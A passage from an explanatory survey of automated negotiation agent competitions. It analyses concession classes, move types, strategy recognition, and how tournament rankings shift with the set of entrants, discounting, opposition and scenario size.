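Baarslag calls the grouping into four classes "necessarily arbitrary". In the 2010 data, no agent had a rate between 0.27 and 0.76 against the hardliner, so the exact boundary hardly mattered. In 2011, four of the eight finalists fell inside that gap, including HardHeaded at 0.622, which would be an inverter with a boundary at 0.5 but a competitor with one at 0.7. Baarslag describes HardHeaded as one of the more competitive finalists and does not assign the 2011 agents to the four classes.

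The class names also suggest that some agents respond to their opponents more than they do. An inverter supposedly does the opposite of its opponent, but a Boulware agent follows the clock and ignores its opponent's concessions. It concedes little to a linear conceder because the two reach a deal before its own demand has fallen far, whereas a hardliner keeps it negotiating until the deadline, when its demand is much lower. By contrast, the designers of the 2011 Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent meant it to reciprocate, yet its rates of 0.169 and 0.876 put it near the inverters. One likely reason is that they also made it concede more when time is running out, and negotiations with a hardliner always reach that point.

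### Classifying single moves

The concession rate takes only the agent's own utility into account, so it treats any sacrifice as a concession, even one that does the opponent no good. In 2011, Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*, instead classified each step from one offer to the agent's next by its effect on both parties:

| Move | Agent's own utility | Opponent's utility |
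|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | Rises | Rises |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls or stays the same |
| Concession | Falls | Rises or stays the same |
| Unfortunate | Falls or stays the same | Falls |
| Nice | Stays the same | Rises |
| Silent | Stays the same | Stays the same |

In the laptop sale from the first section, a seller might move from the high price with a three-year warranty to the middle price with a one-year warranty. This seems like a concession to the seller, whose utility falls from 0.8 to 0.6. But the buyer cares a lot about the warranty, so the buyer's utility also falls, from 0.4 to 0.3. The move is unfortunate, and the seller cannot tell because it does not know the buyer's utilities.

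Hindriks and colleagues ran a tournament among four strategies in three domains and counted the moves. The strategy called Trade-Off looks for offers that resemble the opponent's latest one while keeping its own utility as high as it can. When it represented the city in a negotiation with a police union, the share of its moves that were unfortunate depended heavily on who sat opposite:

| Trade-Off's opponent | Unfortunate moves by Trade-Off |
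|---|---|
| Random Walker | 36% |
| ABMP, which concedes without modelling preferences | 27% |
| Another copy of Trade-Off | 10% |
| An agent that learns its opponent's preferences | 2% |

Trade-Off uses the opponent's offers to estimate what the opponent wants, so random offers mislead it. The domain also mattered. In self-play, ABMP made no unfortunate moves in the police negotiation, where the parties disagreed on every issue, but 21% of its moves in one role of a second-hand car sale were unfortunate. When both parties want the same thing on an issue, conceding on it makes the offer worse for both.

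Counting an agent's moves by type can show when its good result is due to its opponent. In one domain, a Random Walker that never made an offer worth less than 0.6 to itself averaged 0.67 in one role and 0.68 in the other, slightly better than ABMP and Trade-Off. Its moves were spread almost evenly over the fortunate, selfish, unfortunate and conceding types, as expected from chance, so it was the opponent that had found the good deal.

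Hindriks and colleagues also divided the share of moves that help the opponent by the share that do not. ABMP and Trade-Off had almost the same ratio, 4.15 and 4.13, although ABMP does not try to learn its opponent's preferences and Trade-Off depends on learning them. The ratio therefore leaves out much of what the individual moves had shown about a strategy.

### Recognising a strategy from its offers

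An agent could use these classifications only if it could recognize its opponent's strategy during the negotiation. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, trained a neural network to identify the strategy from the sequence of offers. The network's inputs were the utilities of the offers, the changes between rounds, and the six types of move. The opponent used one of ten strategies (eight ANAC finalists from 2014 to 2017, Boulware, and a random bidder), so guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

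When the network had trained on the same domain and on the same set of possible opponent preferences, its average accuracy over four domains was:

| Rounds observed, out of 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 50% | 62% | 67% | 92% |

The largest jump comes in the last twenty rounds. Li and colleagues think this is because most finalists stay tough until near the end, so their last few offers are the most distinctive. By the time the network is reliable, the agent has little or no time left to use the answer, though it could use it the next time it meets the same opponent if the rules allow agents to remember.

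Recognizing an agent's strategy was harder in small domains. The smallest had only 18 outcomes, so an agent that never returns to an earlier offer can make at most 17 concessions in 100 rounds and must repeat its current offer in the others. This makes even a steady conceder look much like a hardliner. Accuracy there was 43% after 60 rounds, compared with 71% in each of the two largest domains.

In a domain it had not trained on, the network's accuracy after 60 rounds fell to between 22% and 58%, depending on the training and test domains. The recognising agent also always played the same tit-for-tat strategy. If it changed its strategy, it would need new training data, because an opponent that adapts would make different offers.

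All of this assumes the opponent comes from the known list of ten. Li and colleagues suggest grouping strategies into broader types so that an agent could classify an unfamiliar opponent, but they expect the boundaries between types to be unclear because some modern agents combine the outputs of several other strategies. They also expect designers to start disguising their agents once recognition works well.

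### Why agents in the same class can rank differently

A concession rate reduces a whole negotiation to one number and leaves out timing. All three time-dependent tactics have a rate of 1 against a hardliner. In a three-minute session of Nice or Die, the Conceder abandons its favourite outcome after 31 seconds and offers full surrender with 29 seconds left, while Boulware holds out for 151 seconds and surrenders in the last three seconds. An opponent that gave way after two minutes would lose to Boulware but not to the Conceder, a difference that their identical rates against the hardliner don't show. Baarslag's definition can also give a rate for any moment in the negotiation, which would reveal the difference, but his published comparisons use only the final value.

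An agent's concession rate also changes with the setting. The AgentK2 of 2011 was identical to the Agent K of 2010, but its rate against the hardliner rose from 0.18 on two scenarios from 2010 to 0.435 on the eight scenarios of 2011. Its rate against the other test opponent rose from 0.12 to 0.232.

Different test opponents could also produce different classes. Gahboninho begins by checking whether its opponent is trying to learn from its concessions, and becomes more selfish if the opponent seems willing to adapt. Neither the linear conceder nor the hardliner learns, so the experiment could not measure how Gahboninho treats adaptive opponents, such as most of the other finalists.

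Agents with similar concession rates could therefore finish far apart. Gahboninho and ValueModelAgent had rates of 0.219 and 0.239 against the linear conceder, but came second and last. HardHeaded and BRAMAgent had rates of 0.622 and 0.642 against the hardliner, but came first and sixth.

The problem would remain even with more precise measurement. In Nice or Die, a hardliner and the adaptive agent both have a concession rate of exactly 0 against each test opponent, so they fall in the same class wherever the boundaries are drawn. Yet, as in the previous section, which one ranks higher depends on how many of each have entered.

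## How much does the winner depend on who else enters?

ANAC 2011 had two rounds with different winners. Gahboninho came first among the eighteen agents in the qualifying round, and HardHeaded came first among the eight that went on to the final. The finalists' average scores, with their places in brackets, were:

| Agent | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho | 0.756 (1st) | 0.740 (2nd) |
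| HardHeaded | 0.708 (2nd) | 0.749 (1st) |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.706 (3rd) | 0.617 (8th) |
| AgentK2 | 0.702 (4th) | 0.681 (4th) |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.701 (5th) | 0.686 (3rd) |
| BRAMAgent | 0.690 (6th) | 0.680 (6th) |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 0.686 (7th) | 0.678 (7th) |
| TheNegotiator | 0.685 (8th) | 0.680 (5th) |

Gahboninho won the first round by 0.048 and lost the second by 0.009. HardHeaded was the only finalist whose score rose.

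Baarslag and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. The ten eliminated agents were weaker than the finalists, and Gahboninho may have been especially good at profiting from weak opponents. The final also used eight scenarios instead of eighteen, and those eight may have suited HardHeaded. Finally, the teams may have changed their agents between the rounds, because they had two weeks to improve them and the organisers gave them the detailed qualifying results.

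### What the finalists earned from one another

The final is easier to analyse, because Baarslag and colleagues published what each finalist earned against every other and against a copy of itself. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so the presence of a third agent could not affect what two agents earned from each other. Anyone can therefore calculate the result of a tournament with a different mix of these eight agents without running it. The sums below are not in the paper, but follow from its payoff table. Part of that table is:

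| Opponent | HardHeaded earned | Gahboninho earned | TheNegotiator earned | Highest earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentK2 | 0.732 | 0.744 | 0.729 | Gahboninho, 0.744 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.674 | 0.707 | 0.661 | IAMhaggler2011, 0.710 |
| Gahboninho | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.656 | Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, 0.716 |
| HardHeaded | 0.576 | 0.574 | 0.651 | TheNegotiator, 0.651 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.793 | HardHeaded, 0.913 |
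| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 0.764 | 0.728 | 0.639 | AgentK2, 0.793 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.783 | 0.824 | 0.688 | Gahboninho, 0.824 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.633 | IAMhaggler2011, 0.714 |

Six agents are the best choice against at least one opponent. HardHeaded, the winner, is the best choice only against IAMhaggler2011, by 0.001. Against three of the eight opponents, the best choice leads by 0.003 or less, which could be due to chance. If all three leads were reversed, Gahboninho would be the best choice against five opponents and HardHeaded against none.

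HardHeaded won because of its matches against Gahboninho. Against the six other finalists, Gahboninho averaged 0.767 and HardHeaded 0.756. But when the two met, HardHeaded earned 0.706 and Gahboninho 0.574.

The scoring formula counts only an agent's own utility, but an agent can still improve its rank by keeping a rival's score down. Baarslag and colleagues write that HardHeaded achieves the highest score against any other strategy in the competition. Their table supports this only in the sense that HardHeaded earned more than its opponent in all seven of its pairings.

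Keeping a rival's score down matters more in a small tournament, because each opponent makes up a larger share of an agent's average. HardHeaded and Gahboninho's scores differed by 0.132 in their matches against each other. Each agent had seven opponents in the final, so this gap moved their averages apart by 0.019. With the seventeen opponents of the qualifying round, the same gap would have moved them apart by only 0.008.

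### Removing finalists and adding copies

HardHeaded comes first in all 127 possible tournaments that include it and at least one of the other seven finalists, so its victory didn't depend on any particular finalist entering. Its narrowest win is in the tournament without the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, where it beats Gahboninho by 0.005.

Adding copies can change the winner, however. Let $S_x$ be the total that agent $x$ earned from its seven opponents in the final, and $U(x, c)$ what it earns against agent $c$. If $k$ extra copies of $c$ enter, the score of $x$ becomes

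$$\frac{S_x + k\,U(x, c)}{7 + k}$$

HardHeaded totals 5.241, Gahboninho 5.176 and TheNegotiator 4.762. If two extra copies of TheNegotiator enter, Gahboninho wins with 0.758 to HardHeaded's 0.756, because it earns 0.041 more from each copy than HardHeaded does. If seven extra copies of HardHeaded enter instead, TheNegotiator comes first with 0.666 and HardHeaded second with 0.662. As the first section showed, Gahboninho would also have won if every agent had met one copy of itself.

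Exact copies are unlikely in a competition, but two teams can easily submit agents that behave alike. In 2011, two more entries resembling TheNegotiator might have changed the winner.

The payoff table also helps to test whether the weaker entrants explain Gahboninho's win in the qualifying round. Gahboninho led HardHeaded by an average of 0.048 per opponent, or 0.816 in total over seventeen opponents. If the finalists had earned the same from one another in that round as they did in the final, HardHeaded would have been 0.065 ahead from those matches. Gahboninho would then have earned 0.881 more than HardHeaded from the ten eliminated agents, or about 0.09 more from each. That is more than twice its largest advantage over HardHeaded against any shared opponent in the final, which was 0.041.

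The eliminated agents could have made that much difference if, for example, many of them failed to reach agreement with HardHeaded. But new scenarios or changes to the agents probably explain part of the reversal, so the 2011 rounds don't show that the change in the field was the only reason the winner changed.

### The repaired agent of 2022

The winner of the 2022 league changed after one team fixed a bug in its agent, LuckyAgent2022. In the official results, from before the repair, DreamTeam109Agent came first of nineteen entrants, only 0.0009 ahead of ChargingBoul (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023, *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition*). LuckyAgent2022 reached agreement in only 34% of its negotiations and came last.

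Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, reran the tournament with the repaired version and five times as many repetitions:

| Agent | Official result | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.724 (2nd) | 0.739 (1st) |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 0.301 (19th) | 0.724 (2nd) |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.725 (1st) | 0.721 (3rd) |
| SuperAgent | 0.704 (3rd) | 0.721 (4th) |

DreamTeam109Agent lost two places, one of them to LuckyAgent2022. It is less clear why ChargingBoul also overtook it. In the rerun, DreamTeam109Agent earned more from the repaired agent than ChargingBoul did, 0.698 against 0.674. If the rest of the tournament had gone as it did in the rerun, DreamTeam109Agent would have needed about 0.76 from the faulty version to reach its official score, and ChargingBoul about 0.40, but the faulty agent's opponents averaged only 0.25 against it.

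The rerun also used new scenarios, because the organisers generated them at random. Both leading agents made about a quarter fewer offers per negotiation in the rerun, possibly because the computers were running more slowly and the deadline was sixty seconds of real time. The official lead was only 0.0009, so any of these differences could have reversed it.

ChargingBoul's results vary more when the whole field is different. *ChargingBoul* reports that the creators of another agent, ANOTO, tested it against several strong agents from past leagues and from the literature. ChargingBoul came tenth in that test, with a score of 0.62. Across three tournaments, the agent came second, first and tenth. The change in opponents may not be the only reason, because the test conditions may also have differed.

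### Every possible group of entrants

Renting also worked out who would have won if only some of the nineteen agents had entered. Each agent can be in or out, which gives $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ groups. Excluding the empty group and the nineteen single-agent groups leaves 524,268 possible tournaments.

Running a separate tournament for each group would have taken far too long. Renting instead took the results of one full tournament and, for each group, kept only the negotiations between its members. This method works only if an agent's behaviour towards one opponent doesn't depend on who else has entered. The 2022 agents could remember earlier negotiations, but as far as Renting knows, each used only its history with the opponent it was currently facing.

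Every agent won at least some of these tournaments. Any one agent takes part in only 262,143 of them, so its wins are best expressed as a share of that number. The percentages here are calculated from Renting's counts, most of which he rounded to the nearest thousand:

| Agent | Place in the full rerun | Tournaments won | Share of those it took part in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1st | 179,000 | 68% |
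| LuckyAgent2022 | 2nd | 127,000 | 48% |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3rd | 58,000 | 22% |
| SuperAgent | 4th | 90,000 | 34% |
| RGAgent | 5th | 25,000 | 10% |
| ProcrastinAgent | 11th | 10,000 | 4% |
| GEAAgent | 18th | 50 | 0.02% |
| SmartAgent | 19th | 583 | 0.2% |

Renting concludes that winning the competition was at least partly a matter of chance, because it depended on which opponents other people submitted. The counts support this for the leading agents. DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner, would have lost more than three quarters of the tournaments it could have entered, and ChargingBoul would have lost about a third. But agents near the bottom almost never win, so the full ranking still separates strong entries from weak ones.

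The number of tournaments makes this evidence look stronger than it is. All 524,268 results come from the same set of pairwise averages, so an error in one average would affect many thousands of tournaments. The groups also contain only agents submitted in 2022. A new kind of agent could change the order in ways that don't appear in any selection from these nineteen.

### How a low-ranked agent can win

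Renting explains why the winner changes in much the same way as the second section did. An agent that concedes can win among agents that refuse to, and an agent that holds out can win among agents that concede.

Renting's payoff table contains examples of both. AgentFish, which came 16th in the rerun, reached agreement in 99.7% of its negotiations. ProcrastinAgent, which came 11th, reached agreement in only 66%. If we place both in two different groups of four, the averages, which are again calculated from the table, are:

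| With PinarAgent and MiCROAgent | Score | With Agent007 and CompromisingAgent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFish | 0.581 | ProcrastinAgent | 0.992 |
| MiCROAgent | 0.492 | CompromisingAgent | 0.727 |
| PinarAgent | 0.486 | Agent007 | 0.707 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.391 | AgentFish | 0.509 |

ProcrastinAgent earned less than 0.1 against both PinarAgent and MiCROAgent, because it seldom reached agreement with either. It earned more than 0.98 against Agent007 and CompromisingAgent. Replacing the first two opponents with the second two in a group of four therefore moves ProcrastinAgent from last place to first, and AgentFish from first to last. AgentFish wins the first group even though it earned less than its opponent in all three of its pairings.

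The number of entrants also matters. SmartAgent came last in the full tournament, even though it earned more than its opponent in seventeen of its eighteen pairings. Three of those leads were small enough to be chance. ChargingBoul came first but earned more than its opponent in only eight pairings. When the two met, SmartAgent earned 0.556 and ChargingBoul 0.427, so SmartAgent would win a tournament with no other entrants.

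SmartAgent did badly overall because it reached agreement in only 57% of its negotiations, compared with 89% for ChargingBoul. Against Agent4410, for example, SmartAgent earned 0.608 and ChargingBoul 0.978. Such differences matter more when there are more opponents, and an agent gains less by keeping one rival's score down.

As in 2011, different agents did best against different opponents. Counting self-play, eight of the nineteen agents scored highest against at least one opponent. ChargingBoul was the best choice against three opponents. LuckyAgent2022 came second overall without being the best choice against any. SmartAgent scored highest against the official winner, DreamTeam109Agent, at 0.921.

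### Markets with many agents of each kind

A competition usually has one copy of each agent, but an open market could contain thousands that use similar strategies. In *Relative Performance of Bilateral Multiattribute Negotiation Strategies in Open Markets*, Brue, Shymanski and colleagues (2023) simulated markets with four kinds of agent: hardliners, Boulware agents, conceders and MiCRO, which makes a small concession whenever its opponent makes a new offer. They left out agents that learn from repeated meetings, because two traders in a large market are unlikely to meet again.

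Brue and colleagues simulated 3,000 negotiations in each of five markets. One market had equal shares of the four kinds of agent. In each of the others, one kind made up 55% of the agents and the other three 15% each. The simulation drew two agents at random for each negotiation, so an agent could meet another of its own kind.

Boulware agents had the highest average utility in all five markets, although their lead over MiCRO was not statistically significant where Boulware agents were the majority. Because they concede late, they profit from conceders but can still get something from a hardliner. These five markets alone don't show that Boulware is the best strategy for every mix of opponents.

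Brue and colleagues then calculated scores for more mixes. They ran 100 negotiations for each pairing of the four kinds, including each kind with itself, and put the averages in a table. Weighting those averages by each kind's share of a market, as in the second section, gives every strategy's expected score in that market.

Boulware was still the best strategy in most mixes. But it lost its lead when it made up more than roughly 60 to 65% of the agents and the other three kinds split the rest equally. In a market of only Boulware agents, a newcomer would earn more as a hardliner or as MiCRO than as another Boulware agent. MiCRO did best when nearly all the other agents were MiCRO too.

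This did not appear in the simulated markets because no kind ever had a share above 55%. Brue and colleagues acknowledge that they would not have found the MiCRO-dominated market from the simulations alone. Their calculation used only 100 negotiations per pairing, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

Hardliners did worse as they became more common, and Brue and colleagues compare them to predators that starve as their prey declines. In some mixes of strategies, even conceders earned more than hardliners. A trader choosing among the four strategies therefore needs to estimate how common each one is.

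### Rivals for the same partner

In ANAC's main league, every agent meets every opponent, and one pair's agreement does not prevent another's. In many markets, sellers also compete for buyers. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market with this kind of competition. Every shipper with goods to move negotiates a price with every carrier, and a matching procedure then decides which agreements go ahead. Shippers prefer their lowest agreed price and carriers their highest, so a carrier can reach a good agreement and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

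The experiment compared nine kinds of negotiating program, with at most one of each kind on each side. In the balanced market there were nine carriers and nine shippers. In the other two markets, the researchers left two programs out of one side and rotated through all 36 possible pairs. The table gives a carrier's average margin, which is the amount by which its price exceeded the usual price for the route, or zero if it got no job:

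| Carrier program | 9 carriers, 9 shippers | 7 carriers, 9 shippers | 9 carriers, 7 shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2, trained to imitate another program | $98.50 (1st) | $111.90 (4th) | $65.10 (2nd) |
| RL, trained by trial and error | $90.40 (2nd) | $142.00 (1st) | $40.80 (5th) |
| OPT, which calculates the offer with the best expected result | $79.80 (4th) | $78.70 (5th) | $75.40 (1st) |

Each market had a different leader, although the top four in the balanced market were statistically tied. RL's results changed the most. It had trained against one opponent at a time, with no rival carriers, so it had never lost a job to a cheaper offer. It got a job 84% of the time when carriers were scarce and 62% of the time in the balanced market. Its rate fell to 16% when shippers were scarce and at least two of the nine carriers had to go without a job.

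The researchers rotated which programs they left out, so these results mainly reflect the balance between carriers and shippers rather than which programs took part. RL faced eight rival carriers in both the balanced market, where it came second, and the market with seven shippers, where it came fifth.

A change in the field does not always change the ranking. In ANAC's supply-chain league, agents manage factories and negotiate with several suppliers or customers at once. In 2022, the organisers ran the final of its simplest track twice, with and without two winning agents from the previous year. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the eight new finalists finished in the same order both times, although their scores differed between the runs by 1.5% to 11%. The two older agents were the weakest in the field, and the winner was well ahead of the runner-up in both runs.

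## Does the ranking change with the bargaining problem?

The ranking can change even if the agents stay the same. *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (Williams, 2012) gives the results of ANAC 2010, in which seven agents negotiated in three scenarios. Nozomi scored highest in Itex vs Cypress, Yushu in England vs Zimbabwe, and Agent K in Travel. Agent K won the competition because it also came second in the other two scenarios.

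Scenarios differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which features change the ranking. Researchers usually compare scenarios by size, discount factor, and two measures called opposition and distribution.

### Opposition and distribution

Opposition measures how far the parties are from both getting what they want. Write $\Omega$ for the set of possible outcomes, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the two parties' utilities. If one outcome were both parties' favourite, it would give them utilities of (1, 1). Baarslag and colleagues define opposition as the distance from that ideal point to the nearest outcome that is actually available:

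$$\text{opposition} = \min_{\omega \in \Omega} \sqrt{(1-U_1(\omega))^2 + (1-U_2(\omega))^2}$$

In the laptop sale from the first section, the nearest outcome is the high price with a three-year warranty, worth 0.4 to the buyer and 0.8 to the seller. The opposition is therefore $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.63$, which is high because the parties disagree about both issues. If two parties divide a fixed sum of money, the nearest outcome is an even split, and the opposition is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$.

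Renting instead measures the distance from the efficient outcome at which the two utilities are most nearly equal. In the laptop sale, that is the middle price with a three-year warranty, and the opposition becomes 0.67. The two definitions differ more for Nice or Die, which has an opposition of 0.84 by the first and 0.99 by the second. Figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

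Distribution measures how far a typical outcome is from being efficient. It is the average distance from each outcome to the nearest efficient one. If $\Omega_P$ is the set of efficient outcomes,

$$\text{distribution} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \; \min_{\omega' \in \Omega_P} \sqrt{(U_1(\omega)-U_1(\omega'))^2 + (U_2(\omega)-U_2(\omega'))^2}$$

Four of the six outcomes in the laptop sale are efficient, so their distance is zero. The other two are each 0.22 from an efficient outcome, which makes the distribution (0.22 + 0.22) / 6 = 0.07. In a scenario with a high distribution, an agent that picks its offers carelessly will often propose deals that are poor for both sides.

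### The eight scenarios of 2011

The final of ANAC 2011 used eight scenarios that differed widely on all these measures:

| Scenario | Outcomes | Opposition | Distribution | Discount factor | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or Die | 3 | 0.840 | 0.000 | 1 | HardHeaded and BRAMAgent, 0.571 | 0.137 |
| Laptop | 27 | 0.160 | 0.295 | 0.424 | IAMhaggler2011, 0.750 | 0.631 |
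| Company Acquisition | 384 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.688 | IAMhaggler2011, 0.813 | 0.747 |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.191 | 0.492 | 0.806 | ValueModelAgent, 0.765 | 0.668 |
| Amsterdam Trip | 3,024 | 0.223 | 0.254 | 1 | Gahboninho, 0.929 | 0.739 |
| Camera | 3,600 | 0.219 | 0.450 | 0.891 | HardHeaded, 0.811 | 0.665 |
| Car | 15,625 | 0.092 | 0.136 | 1 | HardHeaded, 0.958 | 0.786 |
| Energy | 390,625 | 0.445 | 0.149 | 1 | Gahboninho, 0.682 | 0.037 |

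HardHeaded won the tournament but came first in only three scenarios, including one tie. IAMhaggler2011 came first in the two scenarios with the heaviest discounting. ValueModelAgent finished last overall but came first in the Grocery scenario.

The previous section showed that HardHeaded would still have won if any of the other finalists had stayed away. Its win was less secure against a change of scenarios. Without Camera, Gahboninho would have won with an average of 0.750 to HardHeaded's 0.740. This figure and the averages below are not in the paper, but follow from its scores for each scenario:

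| Agent | All eight scenarios | The four with discounting | The four without discounting | All except Energy and Nice or Die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 (1st) | 0.738 (joint 3rd) | 0.759 (2nd) | 0.797 (1st) |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 (2nd) | 0.704 (8th) | 0.776 (1st) | 0.782 (3rd) |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 (3rd) | 0.751 (1st) | 0.622 (6th) | 0.775 (4th) |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 (8th) | 0.738 (joint 3rd) | 0.496 (8th) | 0.793 (2nd) |

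Gahboninho comes first in the scenarios without discounting and last in those with it. HardHeaded wins overall without leading in either half because it does fairly well in both. The undiscounted half also includes Energy and Nice or Die, the two scenarios with by far the strongest opposition, so the halves differ in more than discounting.

### Why two scenarios decided so much

Because the final score is an average over the scenarios, a scenario in which everyone scores about the same has little effect on the ranking. In Company Acquisition, every outcome gives both parties at least 0.5, and the best and worst agents scored 0.066 apart. Coming first instead of last in that scenario added 0.008 to an agent's final score. In Energy it added 0.081, about ten times as much.

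ValueModelAgent finished 0.132 behind HardHeaded, and 98% of that gap came from two scenarios, Energy and Nice or Die. Without them, ValueModelAgent rises from last place to second, 0.004 behind HardHeaded. With only one of them removed, it still comes last.

ValueModelAgent did badly in both because it never accepts an offer worth less than 0.7 before discounting. In Energy, no outcome gives both parties 0.7. Such an outcome would be at most $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.42$ from the ideal point, but the nearest outcome is 0.445 away. ValueModelAgent could therefore accept an offer only if its opponent was willing to settle for less than 0.7, and its score of 0.037 means most of its negotiations there failed. In Car, where opposition is weak, the same rule did little harm, and ValueModelAgent came second with 0.951.

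Strong opposition spreads the scores out because it makes failure more likely, and a failed negotiation scores zero. Baarslag and colleagues point out that Energy and Nice or Die are the largest and smallest of the eight scenarios, so their common feature cannot be size.

### Fixed demands and changing opposition

Williams tested the effect of a fixed demand with an agent called IAMcrazyHaggler2012, which makes random offers above a set threshold and never concedes. He ran it against a copy of itself in the 24 scenarios of ANAC 2012, with three different thresholds:

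| Threshold | Scenarios in which two copies reached agreement | Average score in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 of 24 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 13 of 24 | 0.539 |
| 0.7 | 19 of 24 | 0.645 |

The averages also include what the agents received when they failed to agree, because Williams gave them reservation values of 0, 0.25 or 0.5. Lowering the threshold helped in this test, but if opposition is weak, an agent with a low threshold accepts much less than it could have had.

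Earlier versions of the agent had both problems in real competitions. In 2010, it only made offers worth more than 0.95 to itself, or 0.90 if there was discounting, and it often failed to reach agreement. Its designers lowered the threshold to 0.7 for 2011. But the 2011 scenarios had weaker opposition, so other agents found much better deals, and the agent came 16th of 18 in the qualifying round. The designers then raised the threshold to 0.8 for 2012, again adjusting the agent to the previous year's scenarios.

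### Deadlines and discounting

Deadlines and discount factors reward different behaviour. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) explains that a deadline leads each side to aim for the best agreement it can get before time runs out, while discounting gives both sides a reason to agree sooner.

Suppose an opponent's offers improve steadily from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the deadline. With a discount factor $d$, accepting at time $t$ pays

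$$(0.5 + 0.5t)\, d^{\,t}$$

If $d$ is 0.75, the best choice is to wait until the deadline, which gives a utility of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for accepting at half-time. If $d$ is 0.5, waiting until the deadline gives 0.5, no more than accepting the first offer. The best choice is then to accept 44% of the way through, which gives 0.53. An agent that always waits therefore does well when $d$ is 0.75 but loses utility when $d$ is 0.5, even though the opponent behaves identically in both cases.

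The results of 2011 fit this reasoning, but they do not isolate discounting from everything else that differed between the scenarios. Williams's main experiment does. He took the 24 scenarios of ANAC 2012 and ran each with three discount factors and three reservation values, which made 216 versions. The agents were the eight finalists of that year, with an improved version of his own agent, IAMhaggler2012. The average scores of four of them were:

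| Agent | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.75$ | $d = 1$ (no discounting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMhaggler2012 | 0.538 (1st) | 0.569 (5th) | 0.655 (joint 5th) |
| CUHKAgent | 0.526 (2nd) | 0.597 (joint 2nd) | 0.686 (4th) |
| AgentLG | 0.518 (joint 3rd) | 0.605 (1st) | 0.707 (joint 2nd) |
| TheNegotiator Reloaded | 0.513 (joint 3rd) | 0.550 (7th) | 0.726 (1st) |

Each discount factor produced a different winner, although the agents, outcomes and preferences were the same. Over all 216 versions, AgentLG came first and IAMhaggler2012 fifth.

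IAMhaggler2012 predicts how its opponent's offers will improve, works out when they will be worth most after discounting, and times its concessions to reach agreement then. This leads it to agree early under heavy discounting, but Williams finds that it concedes more than it needs to when discounting is mild or absent. It adapts to its opponent but does not account for the possibility that the opponent may also be adapting to it, or that holding out might win more.

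Williams was testing his own agent, which he had improved after an earlier version came seventh of eight in the competition. That is a reason for some caution about its first place at $d = 0.5$. But he used the same version throughout, so the improvements cannot explain why it dropped to fifth when discounting became milder.

Changing the reservation value, which is what an agent receives if a negotiation fails, had much less effect on the ranking. AgentLG came first or tied for first at all three values. IAMhaggler2012 ended 26.5% of its negotiations early when the reservation value was 0.5, but none when it was 0. An agent may gain by ending hopeless negotiations early, because discounting also shrinks the reservation value, but IAMhaggler2012 stayed between fourth and sixth place.

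### Size and the search for good offers

In a small scenario, an agent can consider every possible deal, but each concession may be large. In Nice or Die, the smallest possible concession lowers an agent's demand from 1 to 0.3. A large scenario allows small concessions but makes good deals harder to find.

How much this matters depends on how many offers the agents have time to make. Baarslag and colleagues report that agents in 2011 could easily exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, and sometimes millions. Even agents that picked offers at random above a target utility could explore most scenarios thoroughly. Williams imposed a gap of at least a hundredth of a second between offers, partly to imitate network delays. This limits two agents to 18,000 offers in three minutes, less than 5% of the possible outcomes in the Energy scenario.

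Choosing offers at random seems to hurt an agent more when the distribution is high. Gahboninho, which does this, came last in Grocery and Camera, the two scenarios with the highest distribution. In Camera, the top three agents (HardHeaded, ValueModelAgent and the Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent) all modelled their opponents' preferences. The pattern is weaker in Grocery, where TheNegotiator came third without such a model. Both scenarios also had some discounting, which may have hurt Gahboninho.

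Baarslag and colleagues expected the Amsterdam Trip to favour agents that learned their opponents' preferences or chose offers quickly, because a random offer there was unlikely to be efficient. Gahboninho scored highest, and the speed of its method may have made up for the randomness of its offers.

The evidence on size alone is less clear. In Williams's experiment, OMACagent came first in scenarios with fewer than 200 outcomes and AgentLG in those with more than 3,500. But size and opposition varied together. The eight scenarios with the strongest opposition included five of the eight small ones, three of the eight large ones and none of the medium-sized ones. OMACagent also came first across those eight, so its success in small scenarios may have been due to strong opposition rather than size.

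Some agents may not be sensitive to the number of possible outcomes. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) describes an agent for negotiations among more than two parties that did well with both 25 and 65,536 outcomes. The agent performed less well in scenarios without discounting.

### Random scenarios in 2022

People designed the scenarios of 2011 one at a time, so each combined several unusual features. For the 2022 league, a program generated scenarios at random, with 4 to 10 issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 outcomes. Renting's rerun of that tournament contains 427,500 negotiations, so even a third of them gives about 15,000 for each agent. He divided them into three roughly equal groups by opposition, using his own definition:

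| Opposition | Average utility | Negotiations that reached agreement | Average utility when they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 0.814 | 93% | 0.877 |
| 0.20 to 0.325 | 0.647 | 83% | 0.784 |
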